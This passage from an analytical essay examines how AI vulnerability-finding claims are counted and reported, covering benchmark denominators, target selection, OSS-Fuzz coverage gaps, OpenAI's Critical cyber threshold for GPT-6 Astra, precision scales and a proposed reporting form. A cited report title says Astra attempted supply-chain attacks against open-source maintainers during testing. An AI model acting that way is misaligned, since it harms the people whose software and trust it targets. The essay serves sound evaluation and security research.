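Sometimes an input also crashed the fixed version, which meant the agent had hit a different flaw or the fix was incomplete. This happened 759 times, in 60 of the 188 projects. Only 35 of those inputs still crashed the latest version of the program. After tracing causes and removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues were left with nine zero-days, so counting all 759 crashes as new vulnerabilities would have overstated the result 84-fold. The nine flaws had existed for an average of at least 969 days.

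Selective targeting can't explain these nine finds, because the agents weren't looking for new flaws. But the list is weighted towards projects with a long record of bugs. Ten projects supply 38% of the 1,507 flaws, so they got about 38% of the attempts.

If all eleven models in the main comparison tried every flaw once, they made about 16,600 attempts, or more than 1,800 for each zero-day. Wang and colleagues also tried other settings and agent systems, so the total was higher. The number of attempts per zero-day is a poor measure of how well these models find zero-days, because they were attempting a different task, in old code.

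Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, which contain 1,748 separate programs to test, and asked them to find any vulnerability. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and 7 zero-days, or 0.4 zero-days per 100 programs. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes and 22 zero-days, or 1.3 per 100. Across both models, about 40% of the crashes were distinct zero-days. If the same share held for Mythos's 595 crashes, they would represent roughly 240 zero-days, but the share could easily be different.

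Because both models searched the same list of projects, the overlap in their finds gives a rough estimate of how many flaws they could have found. GPT-5 found 22 zero-days and GPT-4.1 found seven, including four (18%) of GPT-5's 22. If GPT-4.1 found the same share of all findable flaws, there were about 39, of which the two models together found 25. The true number is probably higher, since models tend to find the same flaws. Mythos's results on similar projects suggest it would be much higher for a stronger model.

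The paper's abstract describes the 188 projects and then reports 34 zero-days, the total from both exercises. Of those 34, 25 came from the separate list of 431, so a reader who divides 34 by 188 would get a misleading 0.18 per project. NYU's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* gives an earlier count of 15 zero-days for the 188 codebases.

### FuzzingBrain's benchmark and its campaigns

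FuzzingBrain, a team led from Texas A&M University, has published results on both fixed and chosen targets. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed set of 77 known flaws in 43 projects. For each flaw, a model gets an old version of the code and a harness that can reach the flaw, but no description of it. The model has up to 100 steps or 30 minutes to produce as many different crashes as it can. The team had planned to give credit only for the known flaw, but changed the scoring because the models often found other defects.

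Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash in 60 of the 77 challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 35. In one challenge, built from the data-format library FlatBuffers, Opus produced 11 different crashes while the other two models produced none. These crashes aren't confirmed zero-days, since the code is old and one defect can cause several crashes that look different.

Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78% of the 77 challenges, whereas Mythos crashed about 9% of the entry points in Anthropic's test. These rates can't be compared directly, because every challenge contains a flaw that somebody has already triggered through the same harness, while many of Anthropic's entry points may lead to no findable flaw. The team also took some of the 77 challenges from its own AI systems' earlier finds, which biases the list towards flaws that such systems can find.

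Publishing every model's result on every challenge allows a closer comparison. Haiku cost the least per challenge crashed, at $1.24, compared with $3.22 for Opus and $5.07 for Sonnet. But 33 of the 35 challenges Haiku crashed were ones that all three models crashed. Of the remaining 44 challenges, Haiku crashed 2, Sonnet 17 and Opus 27.

The team's results on targets it chose itself are harder to interpret. FuzzingBrain's *LLM-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patching* reports 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43, and says the team's harnesses found bugs in "26 of 26 targeted projects". To have even a 50% chance of finding bugs in all 26, a system would need a 97% chance of success in each project. Opus 4.8 succeeded 78% of the time on code with a known, reachable flaw. The team may have kept searching each project until it found something, or it may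 have counted a project as a target only after finding a bug in it. To tell which, readers need to know the budget and stopping rule for each project.

*FuzzingBrain V2* reports 41 zero-days in 19 projects, with a budget of about $200 per project. If the team searched only those 19 projects, each find cost about $93. If it also searched 81 others without success, each find cost about $488. Every row in the paper's results table has at least one find. The table's total is 41 zero-days in 19 projects, but the abstract gives 29 in 12.

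A later run has a more useful denominator. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* reports that the team wrote 472 harnesses for 58 libraries used in or around the Chromium browser, and filed 30 vulnerabilities. That is 0.5 per library, compared with 2.4 per project for the earlier 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. The fall is surprising because the team had since turned to projects with poor fuzzing coverage, which should have been easier targets. The rate probably fell because the 58 libraries include many where the team found nothing, whereas the 26 projects are only those where it found something. The all-time total of 103 vulnerabilities in 56 projects combines these different ways of choosing targets.

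The team once searched under conditions set by outsiders. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) reports that the team's system found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them zero-days, in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA.

### Chosen and sampled projects in QuartetFuzz

Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, tested QuartetFuzz, an AI system that writes harnesses and then fuzzes with them. They fixed a list of 23 projects before writing any harnesses. For 12 of them, the team had an agreement with the maintainers or a request from its sponsor. It picked the other 11 based on GitHub popularity, programming language, recent activity and an accessible issue tracker. Selection by these criteria isn't random, although the paper calls these 11 projects "random".

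| | Collaboration projects | Other projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects | 12 | 11 |
| Bug reports | 24 | 18 |
| Reports per project | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Reports without extra runs | 19 | 18 |
| Reports per project without extra runs | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Fixed or confirmed | 22 | 7 |
| Awaiting review | 0 | 11 |
| Rejected | 2 | 0 |

The difference between 2.0 and 1.6 reports per project is too small to mean much, and it disappears once effort is equal. Every project got five harnesses, with ten hours of fuzzing for each. The team then spent about $500 rerunning harnesses that had found nothing in four of the collaboration projects, using better starting inputs. Those reruns produced five of the 24 reports and cost more than the $300 in model charges for the main run on all 23 projects.

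The sample is too small to show that projects in the two groups have equally many bugs. If reports arrive at random, the original figures are compatible with collaboration projects having anywhere from a third fewer bugs each than the other projects to a little over twice as many. The groups also differed in other ways. The collaboration projects included one in Java and one in JavaScript, and the JavaScript one wasn't in OSS-Fuzz. The collaborating maintainers may also have been unusually willing to deal with bug reports, since 58% of the 50 projects the team approached never replied. Sheng and colleagues attribute the gap in confirmations mostly to slower replies from the other maintainers.

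The comparison also covers only a mild kind of selection, because the team chose both groups before it had any results. It is not evidence that choosing the best results afterwards is harmless.

### Uneven fuzzing within OSS-Fuzz

All these tests draw mainly on OSS-Fuzz, so somebody has fuzzed nearly every project in them, though not necessarily well. Sheng and colleagues used their system to check 586 harnesses from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects and reported 53 faults, of which maintainers confirmed 45. After repair, one harness for OpenCV, an image-processing library, reached almost eleven times as much code. An OpenSSL harness had called functions in the wrong order, and after the team corrected it, it exposed a memory error more than 25 years old.

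A harness can also be correct and still miss the relevant function. *FuzzingBrain V2* describes a text-conversion library, which it calls mature, whose harness called only the standard conversion function. That function sets aside enough memory for its own output. Within 12 minutes, the system found a flaw in a variant that the harness had never tested, which uses memory supplied by the caller.

Gaps in fuzzing coverage are common. The Hacker News (2024) reports Google's claim that AI-written harnesses had increased code coverage in 272 C and C++ projects. Google also said that these harnesses had found a flaw in OpenSSL, probably two decades old, that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found. A random sample from OSS-Fuzz therefore contains well-tested code and almost untested code in unknown proportions.

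The set also omits large parts of the world's software, including closed-source code, such as the Windows drivers that Kim and colleagues searched, and most web applications. Even if the set included web applications, tests that score crashes, such as Anthropic's, would not count access-control flaws like the 24 in OpenEMR.

### Lists that age

Bugs become harder to find in a fixed set of projects as maintainers patch them. If maintainers patched half of the flaws behind Mythos's 595 crashes, an equally good model tested on the updated code might produce only about 300, not far above the older models' results. Anyone comparing the two scores would wrongly conclude that the new model was weaker than Mythos.

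Researchers can avoid this by freezing the code at one version. But people later publish flaws found in that version, and new models may learn about them in training. To check for this, Wang and colleagues compared four models' success on flaws published before and after each model's training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference. GPT-4.1 had the largest gap, reproducing 9.7% of the earlier flaws and 5.6% of the later ones. The risk grows as the frozen version gets older, and developers may also tune their systems to a well-known test.

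Running the old and new models side by side on the latest code solves the ageing problem, because both search for the same remaining bugs. Another option is to keep the rule for choosing targets and draw new ones each round. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the work of turning published flaws into tests, and its set has 920 flaws in 139 projects. Such automation should make it easier to replace old targets, although scores from different rounds are comparable only if the rule produces equally hard targets each time.

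### Reporting well-fuzzed and poorly fuzzed projects separately

Even for a random sample of projects, an accurate total doesn't show which projects the bugs were in. For example, a system might search 100 projects with equal effort and find 40 zero-days, 36 of them in the 20 least-fuzzed projects.

| Group | Projects | Finds | Finds per project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least-fuzzed | 20 | 36 | 1.8 |
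| Others | 80 | 4 | 0.05 |
| All | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |

The overall rate of 0.4 finds per project describes neither group well. It is eight times the rate in the better-fuzzed projects and less than a quarter of the rate in the others. Someone who used it to predict results for well-fuzzed libraries would expect two finds in every five projects, when the better estimate is one in every twenty.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of projects. With 50 projects from each group, the same system would find about 93 zero-days instead of 40 in 100 projects. A rival company could therefore report more than twice as many zero-days without having a better system.

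The total can greatly understate an improvement on well-fuzzed code. If a new model found four times as many bugs in the better-fuzzed group but no more in the least-fuzzed one, the total would rise by only 30%, from 40 to 52.

Reporting the groups separately (stratifying) also shows which estimates rest on few finds. The four finds in the better-fuzzed projects are compatible with a true expected number of about one to ten, so the rate there could be as low as 0.01 or as high as 0.13. A team that mainly wants to know how its system performs on such code should search more of it, but would then have to weight each group by its actual share of OSS-Fuzz when estimating an overall rate.

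A team has to set the groups before the search, or it could move a project with many finds into whichever group suits its argument. Grouping projects by code coverage is better than grouping them by years of enrolment, and grouping individual functions by whether a harness reaches them would be better still. The flawed function in the text-conversion library would then count as unfuzzed code, even though the project might belong in the well-fuzzed group.

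## How "hardened" and "audited" are defined in capability claims

Researchers who report results for well-fuzzed and poorly fuzzed projects separately can use code coverage to distinguish them. Two prominent ratings of AI systems also depend on how mature the targets are, but they describe maturity only in words. OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability refers to "hardened" systems, and the top category in Lbath and colleagues' scale refers to code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years.

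### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the capability levels at which the company has to add safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if, without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" given only a general goal.

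A model rated High needs safeguards before release, while one rated Critical needs them while OpenAI is still developing it. Yet the table that sets these levels does not define "hardened", "critical system" or "many".

"Hardened" is as ambiguous here as it was for Firefox. It can mean that the software has fewer bugs, or that it has defences that limit the damage from each one. "Critical system" might mean software that runs a power station or any program that millions of people depend on, and "many" could mean anywhere from five systems to five hundred.

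OpenAI's plain-language versions don't help much. In a post about preparing for High models, OpenAI described them as able to develop zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Critical as the ability to do this across "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. It's hard to see how a tester could tell a well-defended system from a well-protected one, so in practice the levels must differ mostly in the number of systems and the amount of human help.

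What counts as one system is also unclear. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol's rating as High. In July, that model had produced 166 root exploits for the Linux kernel. These don't amount to "many systems" if the kernel is one system, but they might if each separately maintained part of it counts. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the lower rating, such as how much help the model needed, but outsiders can't tell from the wording.

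### The tests behind the Astra designation

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. The announcement describes four tests.

| Test | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, a benchmark | Known vulnerabilities | Perfect score |
| Internal benchmark | 20 recent high-severity vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | Much higher success rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, with two zero-days found along the way |
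| Expert-led assessment | "Hardened browser" | Escape from the sandbox when the browser opened an HTML file |
| Expert-led assessment | "Hardened operating system" | Root access, starting from an ordinary user's account |

The two benchmarks mainly measure the ability to exploit known flaws, so the claim about zero-days rests on the two expert-led assessments and the two unplanned finds in V8.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that experts supervised the assessments and checked the findings but weren't allowed to suggest research ideas. Astra first broke out of the browser after 29 hours. Investigators then discovered that the build it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public version, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. That correction makes the final result more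 convincing, but the first build could also have passed as a "hardened browser" because the phrase doesn't specify which defences have to be on.

Socket adds that OpenAI disclosed the flaws but is withholding the product names. Withholding them is sensible while the flaws may still be unpatched, but it prevents outsiders from looking up how old the faulty code was or whether anyone had fuzzed it. OpenAI did name V8, so outsiders may eventually be able to identify the two V8 zero-days from Chrome's advisories.

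Irregular, an outside evaluator, also found zero-days with the model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra discovered a memory flaw in an open-source database and built an exploit that ran code on the server. The flaw was in several release lines, including the latest. This is useful independent evidence of ability, but Irregular calls the database "widely deployed", which describes its popularity rather than how much it had already been audited.

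It is unclear whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" systems. If OpenAI had picked two hardened systems at random and Astra had broken both, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 22%, since a model with that rate would break both about 5% of the time. The rate could be even lower if OpenAI also tried targets it didn't mention. But a model that could break 22% of the world's hardened systems could arguably break "many" of them, so even an exact success rate wouldn't settle the question.

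A better argument for the designation is that browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended programs, so a model that can break them can probably break most others. This reading fits the framework's description of the risk, which refers to exploits "for all software". The inference seems reasonable for ordinary programs but weaker for industrial controllers, which may be hard to test without the right equipment.

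The designation didn't need much precision as a safety decision. OpenAI had already tightened its controls in August because it couldn't rule out Critical capability, and waiting for an exact count of broken systems would have been a mistake. The vague wording matters more when a company decides a model is below the threshold, since outsiders can't check that judgement either. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks, and Lbath and colleagues note that such thresholds mostly depend on each lab's internal evaluations.

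### Expert precision on audited code

Lbath and colleagues built their scale to compare claims from different organisations. For each task, such as discovering vulnerabilities, they give a system an autonomy level from A0 to A5 and a correctness category from C0 to C3. Correctness here means precision, the share of a system's reported results that are right.

| Category | Precision | Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
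| C0 | Most results are wrong | Any |
| C1 | Most results are right | Any |
| C2 | As high as an expert's, or about 90% if nobody has published an expert rate | Any |
| C3 | Same as C2 | Code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years |

C3 also requires evidence beyond the developer's word, either checkable details, such as named targets and advisories, or confirmation by an independent party.

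A C3 system can therefore have lower precision than a C2 system. In two C2 results, a security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of Aikido Attack, a commercial agent, and 94.5% of one set of reports produced with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true. Claude Mythos Preview, which is C3 for discovering vulnerabilities without human intervention, had 90.6% of its assessed findings confirmed.

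Audited code should be treated separately because a scanner is likely to be less precise on it. Suppose a scanner raises ten false alarms per million lines, whatever the code's history. In unaudited code, it also finds 90 real bugs per million lines, so its precision is 90%. In code where earlier searches have left only ten bugs per million lines that it can find, its precision falls to 50%. To get back to 90%, it would have to cut its false alarms from ten to about one per million lines. Real scanners won't behave this neatly, but xclow3n's pipeline showed a similar problem on the mature SAML library, where only one of its 18 findings was worth reporting.

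### Where the 90.6% came from

The figure for Mythos comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of them and judged 1,587 to be real.

This rate covers all the projects together. Anthropic says they "collectively underpin much of the internet", which describes their importance. Some have surely had years of expert review and fuzzing, but others may have had little.

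Lbath and colleagues also cite Carlini and colleagues' report of bugs in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD. Mozilla's work on Firefox supports a separate C3 rating at a lower autonomy level, where people still prepare each target or step in when the agent gets stuck. These projects are the clearest examples of audited targets behind the label. But a few well-documented bugs can't establish a precision rate, and the 90.6% figure isn't specific to audited code.

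The confirmation rate on audited code could be quite different from the overall 90.6%. If 350 of the 1,752 findings came from audited code and the firms confirmed 75% of them, a 94.5% rate on the rest would still give the same overall figure. Mythos would then be C1 on audited code and C2 elsewhere. Nothing published shows that this happened, but the overall figure doesn't rule it out.

Rates for individual projects would be better evidence. Lbath and colleagues mention a confirmed share of 97% at wolfSSL. Anthropic describes wolfSSL, a cryptographic library, as known for its security. Similar figures from a dozen named projects with long audit histories would directly support the C3 label.

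Precision also depends on who judges the reports. When Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 41 of them (91%) described a real problem, but the maintainers accepted only five (11%) as vulnerabilities. For a project as mature as curl, 91% precision would qualify for C3, while 11% would be C0. Lbath and colleagues require the maintainer, the vendor or an independent check to confirm a finding as "a real vulnerability". An outside firm and a maintainer could easily disagree about the 36 reports that curl classed as ordinary bugs.

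Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questions Anthropic's precision on similar grounds. He counted 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones in the company's public ledger, but the withdrawn findings made up only 9% of its 2,736 entries, and most of the others were still waiting for a fix. His point about severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had graded, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects more generally that Anthropic asks people to trust figures whose details it won't release.

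Even a well-supported C3 rating doesn't measure how many bugs a system missed. Lbath and colleagues chose precision because people can check every reported bug, but nobody knows how many a real program still contains. For example, one scanner might report ten bugs in a program that has 100, and nine of the ten might be real. Another might report 90, of which 81 are real. Both have a precision of 90% and would get the same category, although the first missed 91 bugs and the second missed 19. A company could improve its category by reporting only the findings it was surest of.

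C3 helps a maintainer decide whether a system's reports are worth reading. Judging whether the code is now nearly free of bugs requires recall, the share of existing bugs that the system finds. Lbath and colleagues record recall separately when a source provides it.

### A young component, an unreviewed login and an AI sweep

Ksmbd, the file-sharing component added to the Linux kernel in 2021, is a difficult case for both definitions. A bug in ksmbd counts as a find in audited code if "code" means the whole kernel, which experts and fuzzers have examined for much longer. The claim is weaker if "code" means ksmbd alone, which had only five years of history by 2026 and which syzbot is poorly suited to testing. Lbath and colleagues' definition doesn't specify whether it applies to the project or the component, or how many years it requires.

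A kernel can be called "hardened" because an administrator has switched on every available defence, and many of those defences also protect ksmbd. A working exploit against ksmbd would then show skill at getting past the defences, but the underlying bug may still have been easy to find.

Suppose the developers of a mail server have fuzzed its message parser for ten years, but nobody has ever reviewed the code that checks passwords. A model then finds a way to log in as another user. The find could count towards the Critical level because the server is hardened against memory errors and many companies depend on it. But that hardening doesn't protect against the login flaw, which a weak finder might also have spotted.

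Whether the login code counts as audited depends on what "examined" means. The fuzzer may have run that code millions of times, but it only checked for crashes. If running the code is enough, the flaw appears to have survived years of scrutiny. If experts must also have read the code, the login code doesn't qualify, and neither does the parser unless someone reviewed it by hand.

C3 also doesn't account for recent AI searches. Suppose nobody had audited or fuzzed a small library until last month, when an AI system searched it and the maintainers fixed 60 bugs. The library falls outside C3 because it hasn't had years of examination by experts and fuzzers. Yet a similar AI system might now find fewer bugs there than in a project with ten years of fuzzing and no AI search. A project can also fit C3 both before and after AI-assisted searches lead to changes in its code, as curl did.

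Firefox's Brian Grinstead counted searches by several generations of AI models as part of "hardening." If OpenAI uses the word the same way, the Critical level becomes harder to reach each time an older model helps fix vulnerabilities in software. That would be reasonable for a measure of current danger, but two models rated a year apart would have faced different tests.

A search also hardens code only if the maintainers fix the bugs it finds. Maintainers fixed only a quarter of the bugs in the Anthropic reports that firms had reviewed. If the small library's maintainers had fixed the same share of its 60 bugs, an attacker could still use the other 45.

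## What a report should say about its targets

Vague words such as "hardened" would mislead readers less if reports also listed earlier searches for bugs in the target. Fuzzing researchers faced a similar problem years earlier, because a new fuzzer's bug count depends on which programs its inventors test it on. Two large reviews of fuzzing papers describe common problems.

### Lessons from fuzzing research

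In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 papers that proposed better fuzzers and found problems with every evaluation. The median paper tested seven real programs, and most papers didn't explain why their programs were representative. Few papers used the same programs in the same versions, so their results were hard to compare.

Klees and colleagues showed that the choice of programs can change whether one fuzzer appears better than another. They compared the fuzzer AFL with AFLFast, a modified version of it. AFLFast was better at producing crashes on three programs in which its inventors had already found crashes. On two programs from other researchers' tests, FFmpeg and the image converter gif2png, they found no statistically significant difference. They also showed that crash counts can greatly overstate the number of bugs. AFL's rule for spotting duplicates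 treated more than 57,000 crashing inputs for one program as different, but they came from about nine bugs.

Six years later, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) published a larger review, *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*. They collected 289 papers from 2018 to 2023 and studied a random 150 in detail. Those papers used 753 different targets, of which 576 appeared in only one paper.

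Schloegel and colleagues also checked whether CVE records were good evidence of a fuzzer's success. Of the 150 papers, 59 claimed at least one record, and the researchers looked up 339 records from 35 of those papers.

| Status of the record | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, and fixed or acknowledged by the developers | 145 | 43% |
| Details still hidden | 88 | 26% |
| Ignored by the maintainers | 69 | 20% |
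| Invalid | 37 | 11% |

Even excluding the hidden records, only 58% of the records were valid and fixed or acknowledged. In 14 of the ignored cases, the developers had abandoned the project years earlier or it had almost no users. Schloegel and colleagues blame the pressure on researchers to report many vulnerabilities. If each record earns credit, a neglected project is the easiest place to get one. Researchers can also get several records from one bug, and six of the records referred to the same bug in mjs, a small JavaScript engine.

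A target's settings can matter as much as its name. One paper presented a fuzzer for finding programs that run out of memory but did not disclose that the memory limit for one target had been lowered. When Schloegel and colleagues restored the normal limit, the claimed crashes disappeared.

Schloegel and colleagues advise researchers to state the exact version of each target and explain any changes to it. They recommend avoiding projects that are insecure by design or have been inactive for years, and leaving CVE requests to the maintainers. They also suggest running other up-to-date fuzzers on the same target to see whether they find the same bugs. This check would be especially useful for claims about AI, because bugs that an existing tool can find in an afternoon are better evidence that the target was neglected than that the new system is skilled.

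### Proposals for AI finds

Lbath and colleagues advise people who search for vulnerabilities with language models to publish how many targets and reports each result comes from. They describe this advice as their own deduction, untested against public records. These counts would supply an important part of the denominator, but they wouldn't show which targets yielded nothing or how much effort each one received. Lbath and colleagues also want vulnerability records to name the tool that found the flaw. FreeBSD's Colin Percival had already made a similar request, telling people who submit reports to say whether they had used AI.

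Academic trackers need such labels. UC Berkeley's Vulnerability Initiative, whose ranking AISLE cites, counts vulnerabilities attributed to AI. etn.se's *Statistik* put its total at 361, about 2% of new vulnerabilities, and called that very probably a lower bound. Finds reach the public records late, and it's often unclear which reports involved AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, the security firm VulnCheck combined the tracker's data with Garrity's list of Project Glasswing finds.

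A tracker's totals depend on the targets that searchers chose. AISLE's 38 OpenEMR records, for example, would make up more than a tenth of a collection of 361. To compare systems fairly, a tracker would have to record something about each target's history as well as the name of the tool.

Target choice also affects how dangerous AI finds appear to be. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) rated 39% of the vulnerabilities that AI had probably found as low risk, compared with 69% of the rest, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Google's analysts think this gap largely reflects the tendency of research programmes to point AI at infrastructure and sensitive privilege boundaries, so it may not mean that AI is better at finding serious bugs.

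Some searchers already publish part of what readers need. A public dashboard from Trail of Bits covers 70 codebases and 2,036 potential bugs, including reports that reviewers closed during triage. It lists 466 merged fixes, 213 fixes awaiting a merge, and 1,357 bugs as "reported + confirmed". These three numbers add up to exactly 2,036, so the last one probably counts everything without a fix, confirmed or not. Readers can therefore see the total number of potential bugs, but can't calculate what share of the reports were right.

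FuzzingBrain gives better detail about one flaw in OpenLDAP, a directory server. It names the faulty function, the bug tracker entry and the commit that fixed the flaw. Outsiders can use these to check how old the code is and whether a harness reached it.

### Big Sleep and SQLite

Google Project Zero (2024) is a good early example of how to describe a target. It explains how Google's Big Sleep agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a memory flaw in the database engine SQLite in 2024, and why fuzzers hadn't found it.

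The team picked SQLite because competitors at DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had already found a bug there. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes. The agent found a flaw in generate_series, an optional feature that produces a list of numbers. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day the team reported it, before it reached an official release.

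SQLite had been fuzzed for years, but when the team checked what that fuzzing covered, they found that fuzzers had barely tested the current version of its generate_series function. The OSS-Fuzz harness left the function out, and another harness contained an older version without the bug. A third setup could have tested the right program, but hardly anybody seemed to use it.

The team then tried to find the bug by fuzzing. It ran AFL on the same program the agent had searched, after making sure the starting inputs contained the necessary keywords. AFL didn't find the bug in 150 CPU-hours. That is useful evidence, but 150 hours is short compared with years of continuous fuzzing. A fuzzer that needs 50 hours on average to find a bug would still miss it in about 5% of 150-hour runs.

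Google Project Zero acknowledged that its test was limited because AFL is poorly suited to text such as database queries. It thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as its agent. AFL had been quite effective at finding SQLite bugs in 2015, but the team suggested that AFL had since reached saturation there.

The account gives less detail about effort. The team reports collecting "a number of recent commits" but doesn't give the number or the cost of the search. It did disclose that the agent's copy of SQLite had debugging checks switched on, which stopped the program as soon as the faulty value appeared. An ordinary build would have continued and corrupted memory. Readers need to know about such settings because they can make a bug easier to notice.

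### Ways to measure maturity

The Big Sleep team had to inspect individual harnesses to learn how mature its target was. Most announcements instead cite facts that are easier to look up, each of which can mislead.

**Years in OSS-Fuzz** show how long a project has been fuzzed, but not how thoroughly, because a project with one poor harness can be enrolled for as long as a project with twenty good ones.

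A report should state **harness coverage**, meaning which functions a project's fuzzing harnesses reach. Fuzz Introspector, a tool for analysing fuzzing setups, shows this. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because fuzzers can run a faulty line many times and still miss the flaw, as they did in FFmpeg. Coverage percentages also depend on the measurement method. Schloegel and colleagues checked one comparison in which a new fuzzer seemed to cover 8.4% more of a program than its rival. When they excluded code that a testing tool had added, the lead shrank to 1.7%.

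A published audit can give the scope, dates and amount of staff time, so it is often the best evidence of human review. But at least one of the curl flaws published in autumn 2026 was already in the code when Trail of Bits audited the project in 2022. Without checking the audit's scope, we can't tell whether the auditors missed the flaw or weren't required to read that code.

**Past CVE records** show that somebody has found bugs. A long list can result from thorough searching or poor programming, and it doesn't show that the bugs are gone. Schloegel and colleagues found that mjs's bug tracker seemed to be flooded with fuzzer reports, although nobody had updated the project for two years.

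**A bug bounty** gives people a reason to search, but only for the kinds of flaw it pays for. The number of reports received for each component, including rejected ones, is more informative than the fact that a bounty exists. People may keep searching after a bounty ends, as happened with curl in 2026.

**OpenSSF Scorecard**, from the Open Source Security Foundation, rates a project's security practices from 0 to 10. Some of its checks are relevant, such as whether the project uses fuzzing and reviews code changes, but a project can raise its score by signing its releases, which finds no bugs. The foundation's **Criticality Score** estimates a project's importance from signs such as its number of contributors, so it has the same weakness as GitHub stars.

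**The age of the code** and its recent changes are easy to find in the project's version history. People have had more time to search old code, but they may not have done so, as FreeBSD's file server shows. The age of a line can also differ from the age of the vulnerability, as it did in FFmpeg.

**Earlier AI scans** of a target matter a great deal when assessing a new AI system, as curl's history shows, but they are among the hardest past bug searches to look up. "Scanned by AI" could mean one low-budget pass or a thousand runs by a strong model, so each entry should give the model, the budget, the date, the version scanned and the fixes that followed.

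All these measures describe past searching, but we most want to know how many bugs an ordinary search would still find. A baseline run, as the fuzzing researchers recommend, measures this more directly. For an AI claim, the baseline could be a standard fuzzer, an older public model or both, run on the same version of the target with a stated budget. If the baseline finds dozens of bugs, the target is immature for that method, whatever its reputation. Finding none is weaker evidence that the target is mature, because the code may have had few bugs to begin with or the baseline may be poor.

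### A short reporting form

Published advice covers perhaps half of what readers need to interpret a zero-day count. The form below combines that advice with items marked "synthesis", which follow from cases such as OpenSSL, curl and Linux.

| Item | What to state | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rule | How and when the team chose its targets | Klees and colleagues on justifying the choice; timing is synthesis |
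| All targets tried | Every target, including those with no finds | Lbath and colleagues on the number; results for each target are synthesis |
| Component and commit | The part searched, its exact version and any unusual settings | Schloegel and colleagues on versions and settings; component is synthesis |
| Prior search by method | Known fuzzing, audits, bounty reports and AI scans of that component, with dates | Synthesis, modelled on Google Project Zero |
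| Baseline | What an established tool finds in the same version | Schloegel and colleagues |
| Effort | Runs, cost and staff time for each target | Klees and colleagues on runs and running time; cost and staff time are synthesis |
| Confirmed finds by severity | The maintainers' verdicts and grades, with the number of reports sent | Lbath and colleagues on the number of reports; severity is synthesis |
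| Age of each bug | When the flaw entered the code | Synthesis |

Suppose a company announces that its AI system found 14 zero-days in Pellucid, a fictional image library that OSS-Fuzz has fuzzed for nine years. The completed form might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Selection rule | Twelve image libraries that the company's customers use, listed before the first run |
| All targets tried | Pellucid: 14 zero-days. Four other libraries: 6 in total. Seven libraries: none |
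| Component and commit | Pellucid's development version of 3 August 2026, with its commit number and default settings. Main decoder: 3 finds. Reader for an old camera format: 11 finds |
| Prior search by method | Main decoder: 82% harness coverage, an audit in 2021, and an AI scan in April 2026 after which the maintainers fixed all nine reported bugs. Camera reader: none known |
| Baseline | Standard fuzzer, ten 24-hour runs on each component, with a new harness for the camera reader. It found 8 of the 11 camera bugs and none of the decoder bugs |
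| Effort | 40 runs and $800 for each library, or 480 runs and $9,600 in total, plus 60 hours of staff time |
| Confirmed finds by severity | Main decoder: 1 high, 1 medium, 1 low. Camera reader: 3 medium, 8 low. The company sent Pellucid 21 reports, of which 5 were ordinary bugs and 2 were wrong |
| Age of each bug | Main decoder: six years, two years and three weeks. Camera reader: ten years for all 11 |

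The announcement is accurate, but the form supports a much narrower claim about skill. Eleven of the 14 bugs were in code that nobody is known to have searched, and a standard fuzzer found eight of those 11 once somebody wrote a harness. Of the three decoder bugs, one was introduced after both the audit and the earlier AI scan. Another went undetected through some fuzzing and the AI scan. Only the six-year-old bug was present during the audit, the AI scan and years of fuzzing, and readers should still check whether a harness reached it.

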